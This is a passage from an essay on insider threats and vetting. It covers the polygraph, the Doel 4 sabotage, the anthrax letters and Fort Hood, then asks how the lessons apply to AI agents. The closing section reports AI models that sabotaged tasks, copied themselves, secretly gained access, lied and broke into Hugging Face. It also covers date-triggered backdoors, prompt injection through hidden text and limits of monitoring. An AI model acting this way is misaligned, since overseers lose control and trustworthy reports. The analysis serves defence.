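The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening staff. It said that if agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not directly to action against the employee. Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually follow up a positive result with a better test, and no such test exists for lying.

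Polygraphs may still have some use because people believe in them. Some employees confess during the examination, and the prospect of facing one may deter others from applying for the job or breaking the rules. But the council found no evidence that people confess more readily with a real polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real. Officials may also trust the polygraph too much and relax other precautions because everyone has passed.

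Congress had already told the Energy Department to revise its polygraph programme and to take the council's review into account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Most AI companies couldn't copy the programme, because a 1988 federal law forbids most private employers to screen staff with lie detectors.

Background checks and interviews face the same problem as the polygraph because offenders are rare, though the council's conclusion doesn't show that they are equally inaccurate. The council found no serious studies of how well the polygraph works when combined with other checks.

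### The open valve at Doel

On 5 August 2014, someone at Belgium's Doel nuclear power station opened a valve by hand and drained the oil from the steam turbine of its fourth reactor. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes. Without oil, the turbine seized. BRF, Belgium's German-language public broadcaster, adds that the saboteur had turned round the sign on the valve so it still read "closed". The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant and didn't affect the reactor.

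An early estimate put repairs at €30 million. BRF's later figure of nearly €140 million also includes the cost of the outage, which lasted until 19 December.

Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. They couldn't work out which one because no camera covered the valve and too many people could have reached it, since the plant hadn't tailored its badges to each person's job. They closed the case after about seven years without charging anyone.

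Vetting at the plant had already missed at least one dangerous man. Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor, passed a security review in 2009 and worked in the plant's vital areas, then left in late 2012 to fight for terrorists in Syria. He can't have opened the valve, because he had been gone for well over a year when it was opened.

BRF reports that the plant dismissed 60 employees over security concerns in the months after the sabotage, and that some of them had apparently become radicalised. Nobody has shown that any of the 60 opened the valve, so the saboteur may have kept his job.

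The plant also made sabotage harder for everyone who stayed. *Doel 4*, a statement by the operator, Electrabel, lists many more cameras, extra locks on major equipment, stricter access controls and areas that staff may no longer enter. Belgium's nuclear regulator also required a two-person rule in certain areas of all the country's nuclear plants, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. These measures don't depend on knowing who the saboteur was or why he did it. If they had been in place in August 2014, he would have needed an accomplice or an inattentive colleague, and a camera might have recorded him.

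### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no court tested the evidence. A scientific review found that the spores were consistent with those in a flask in his laboratory, but that the link wasn't definitive.

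A court-ordered panel, mostly psychiatrists, later examined how Ivins had been able to work with anthrax. According to CBS News' *Panel*, the panel found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance if investigators had known about it. He left that history off his medical forms. He named a psychiatrist on other disclosure forms, but investigators never interviewed her or read her records. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, notes that the panel recommended changes to the screening of people who handle dangerous agents.

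The case is partly one of weak vetting. An army officer told CBS News that Ivins received a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and that the army didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. If he sent the letters, the checks before the attack were poor, and the later ones approved a man who had already killed five people.

The panel had advantages no employer would have had. It could read sealed medical records going back to 1978, it started from the assumption that Ivins was probably guilty, and its chairman had consulted with the FBI during the investigation. A vetting officer who saw the same history in 1980 would have had to decide whether this patient, unlike many others with psychiatric problems, was dangerous. Rejecting everyone with psychiatric problems would teach scientists to hide their illnesses or avoid treatment, which would make the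 dangerous ones harder to identify.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, suggest that Ivins may not have intended to kill anyone. They think he wanted to revive interest in the danger of anthrax, which would have brought attention and money to his research. They also mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear plant to show that the plant needed better security and to earn a reward. An engineer might plant a backdoor in an AI model for similar reasons, and a loyalty check could miss an engineer who believed he was helping.

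### Why people miss the signs

Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected cases in which organisations failed to stop insiders. In several of them, the warning signs were obvious. Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009.

Hasan's superiors had reasons to do nothing. Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, and the army was short of psychiatrists. Some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his views would look discriminatory. He was also about to move to another base, where other officers would be responsible for him. The army's detailed notes on him stayed at each post, while the evaluations that followed him were all positive. Two counterterrorism offices knew that he had emailed a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring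 Hasan.

AI companies could easily make the same mistakes. A manager who wants a difficult engineer to leave her team may give him a good reference for a job on another team, where he can edit training data.

Colleagues may also fail to report warning signs. Between 2002 and 2008, Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants, where he could move around without an escort except in the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned some of them to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none reported him. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

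According to one study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure had already worried their supervisors or colleagues. Worrying behaviour could still be an unreliable sign of sabotage if many innocent people show it too. Suppose 97% of future saboteurs and 10% of everyone else show it. In the company of 3,000, about three saboteurs and 300 innocent people would worry their colleagues, so only about one in 100 of them would be a saboteur. The study also couldn't include saboteurs whom nobody caught, and they may have behaved more normally.

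Too many false alarms can make people stop responding. In 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee and hammered on the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. They had set off several detectors on the way in. But a new system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of investigating. An AI company that flagged 152 employees every year and found nothing wrong with most of them could expect its investigators to lose interest too.

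Insiders can also study the system meant to catch them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided jobs that required a polygraph. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend especially close monitoring of people who know how an organisation guards against insiders.

### Why good evidence is scarce

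Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often vetting works. When vetting succeeds, there may be no incident to study. A company that rejects an applicant, for example, never finds out whether he would have deleted its models. To measure vetting's success rate properly, researchers would have to give access to a random sample of people who failed vetting, and no company would agree to that.

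The number of people a vetting system turns away doesn't show that it works, because a system with useless criteria would also reject people. Security officials sometimes cite this number anyway. NDTV's *Brussels attacks stoke fears about security of Belgian nuclear facilities* quotes an official who said that 40 people had been refused entry to Belgium's nuclear sites in the past year, and that this showed the system was working.

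Several years without known sabotage are only weak evidence that a company's vetting works. Suppose that without vetting a company would suffer one act of sabotage per decade on average, and that vetting halves the rate. The company would have a 37% chance of a decade without sabotage if it vetted nobody, and a 61% chance if it did vet people. The evidence is even weaker because the company might not have noticed some of the sabotage.

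*Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats*, a review that draws on 35 years of studies, many by the US defence department's personnel security research centre, reports that researchers understand some types of insider threat better but that significant gaps remain in others. Martin and Mercer call the evidence base "flimsy". They note that narcissism, psychopathy and a manipulative personality slightly raise the risk that someone will become an insider. The risk remains very small even then, so a personality test would be a poor reason to reject anyone.

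Better records of security incidents would help show how well vetting prevents sabotage. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety accidents, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents. The Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's AI suppliers to report sabotage could begin such a record for AI, though it wouldn't include attacks that never happened.

### Delay, distrust and dissent

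Thorough vetting takes time. In 2018 the US government's backlog of background investigations reached about 725,000, and many applicants for top-secret clearances waited more than a year. If an AI company hired 200 engineers and each waited six months for access, it would lose 100 person-years of work. It could give them temporary access while they waited, but then a saboteur could act before the check was finished.

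Vetting can also drive away the people a company most needs. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could lower morale and discourage people with rare skills from working at the US national laboratories. An AI researcher with several job offers might well turn down an employer that asks about her relatives.

Distrust can make a company less secure if staff stop talking to the security team. An engineer may keep quiet about a colleague's drinking if she thinks that reporting it will end the colleague's career. She may also keep quiet about a suspicious message from a foreign recruiter if she expects to lose her own access for mentioning it.

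People who object to their employer's conduct are particularly likely to be wrongly suspected. In the study of computer saboteurs, 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute, and most of the attackers already had a reputation for being disgruntled. An engineer who lost an argument with her manager about an unsafe model would also fit that description. If the company cut off her access every time she complained, other staff would learn to hide their concerns. The company could protect honest critics by having someone outside her management decide whether her conduct, rather than her opinions, justified further scrutiny.

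Bunn and Sagan recommend addressing grievances before they become dangerous, for example by giving staff an independent person to complain to and dealing with bullying managers. They also recommend rewarding people who point out security weaknesses. These measures cost little and are better for the 150 innocent people on the list than another interview.

Senior people often escape the rules that apply to everyone else. John Deutch, while director of the CIA, handled highly classified information on an insecure computer connected to the internet. Few people at the agency were in a position to tell him to stop. An AI company's head of security would have the same difficulty stopping a chief executive from changing a model without the usual approval. The board could appoint someone to review executives' access, and the two-person rule could apply to executives too.

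Bunn and Sagan also use the example of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In 1984, after the army had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials advised her to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused because she thought this would contradict her claim to be secular, and two Sikh guards later killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons. That seems too simple here, because the advice would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. More checks on anyone carrying a gun near her would have been fairer, and would also have covered potential assassins of other religions.

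### Can weak checks add up to a strong defence?

Supporters can accept nearly all of this and still defend vetting. They don't need to predict exactly who will become a saboteur if they can combine vetting with measures that make sabotage difficult for anyone.

Suppose that, without protection, 100 people across the industry would sabotage a model over some period. Vetting keeps out 30 of them. Narrow access stops 60% of the remaining 70, leaving 28. Colleagues who review changes catch half of those before they do harm, leaving 14. No measure is especially good on its own, but together they prevent 86% of the sabotage.

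Most of this reduction comes from limiting access and reviewing changes, which would have cut the number of attacks from 100 to 20 even without vetting. Vetting prevents another six. That might justify vetting if each attack could ruin a model that hospitals depend on, but perhaps not if the company could restore everything from a backup.

The calculation also assumes that the measures fail independently. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland took £26 million from a bank whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. They allegedly held both managers' families hostage. Coercion like this would defeat a two-person rule and background checks at the same time, because neither manager had to be dishonest. Insiders can also work together, and about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider crimes involved more than one insider.

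Still, the argument for layers is strong, because they help protect against people whose behavior nobody can predict. Doel's operator could lock the valve without knowing who had opened it. An AI company can keep copies of a model where no single employee can reach them, which limits the damage if vetting, access limits and colleagues all fail to stop an attacker.

### When the insider is an AI agent

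Companies and governments increasingly give AI agents the kind of access they used to give only to staff. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that the Pentagon has put AI models on classified networks, and that agents its personnel create can work with sensitive unclassified data. Most US rules on insider threats define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so they may not require anyone to monitor AI agents as closely as human staff.

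In experiments, some AI models have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, secretly given themselves more access and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does this in an artificial test may not do it at work, but they still call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. That goes too far, because software differs from people in ways that matter for vetting. Several of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour, so they have some interest in agencies doing more testing.

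Some parts of vetting people also apply well to AI models. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in conditions like those of its future job, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions and decide in advance what conduct would end its access. Martin and Mercer compare a model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, to a CV. They also suggest that a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep records of models' past misconduct, similar to criminal records.

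Other parts have no good equivalent. An AI agent has no debts, and threatening its family or offering it a bribe makes no sense. Where a model was trained may loosely correspond to a person's nationality, and the quality of its training data to the company a person keeps. Nobody can send an agent to prison, and it's often unclear which human should be responsible for what it does. Martin and Mercer therefore think deterrence should aim at outsiders who might try to corrupt an agent.

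Models are much easier to test than people. A company can put a model through the same temptation 3,000 times overnight, which it can't do with an engineer. Those 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing a model that misbehaved at random in one task out of every 1,000. The calculation fails if the misbehaviour isn't random. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to turn malicious on a certain date, and no number of tests before that date would necessarily expose them. Tests can also be dangerous, as OpenAI found when the models it was testing broke into Hugging Face.

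An AI agent can also change much faster than a person. A foreign intelligence service might spend months recruiting an engineer, but an attacker might compromise an agent with a few lines of text hidden in a document it reads, even if a check that morning had found nothing wrong.

A two-person rule works because two administrators are unlikely to have the same weakness. It would add little protection if it relied on two copies of one model, since they have all the same weaknesses. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other. That should help, though models trained on much the same internet text might still make some of the same mistakes.

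A company can record everything an agent does and suspend it immediately, without worrying about privacy or employment law. False alarms also do much less harm, because suspending an agent for an hour doesn't damage anyone's reputation or take away their salary. The company can therefore monitor agents far more strictly than it would monitor staff. But if its agents took a million actions a day and the monitoring software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would have 1,000 false alarms a day to check, and might soon start ignoring alarms, as the guards at Y-12 did.
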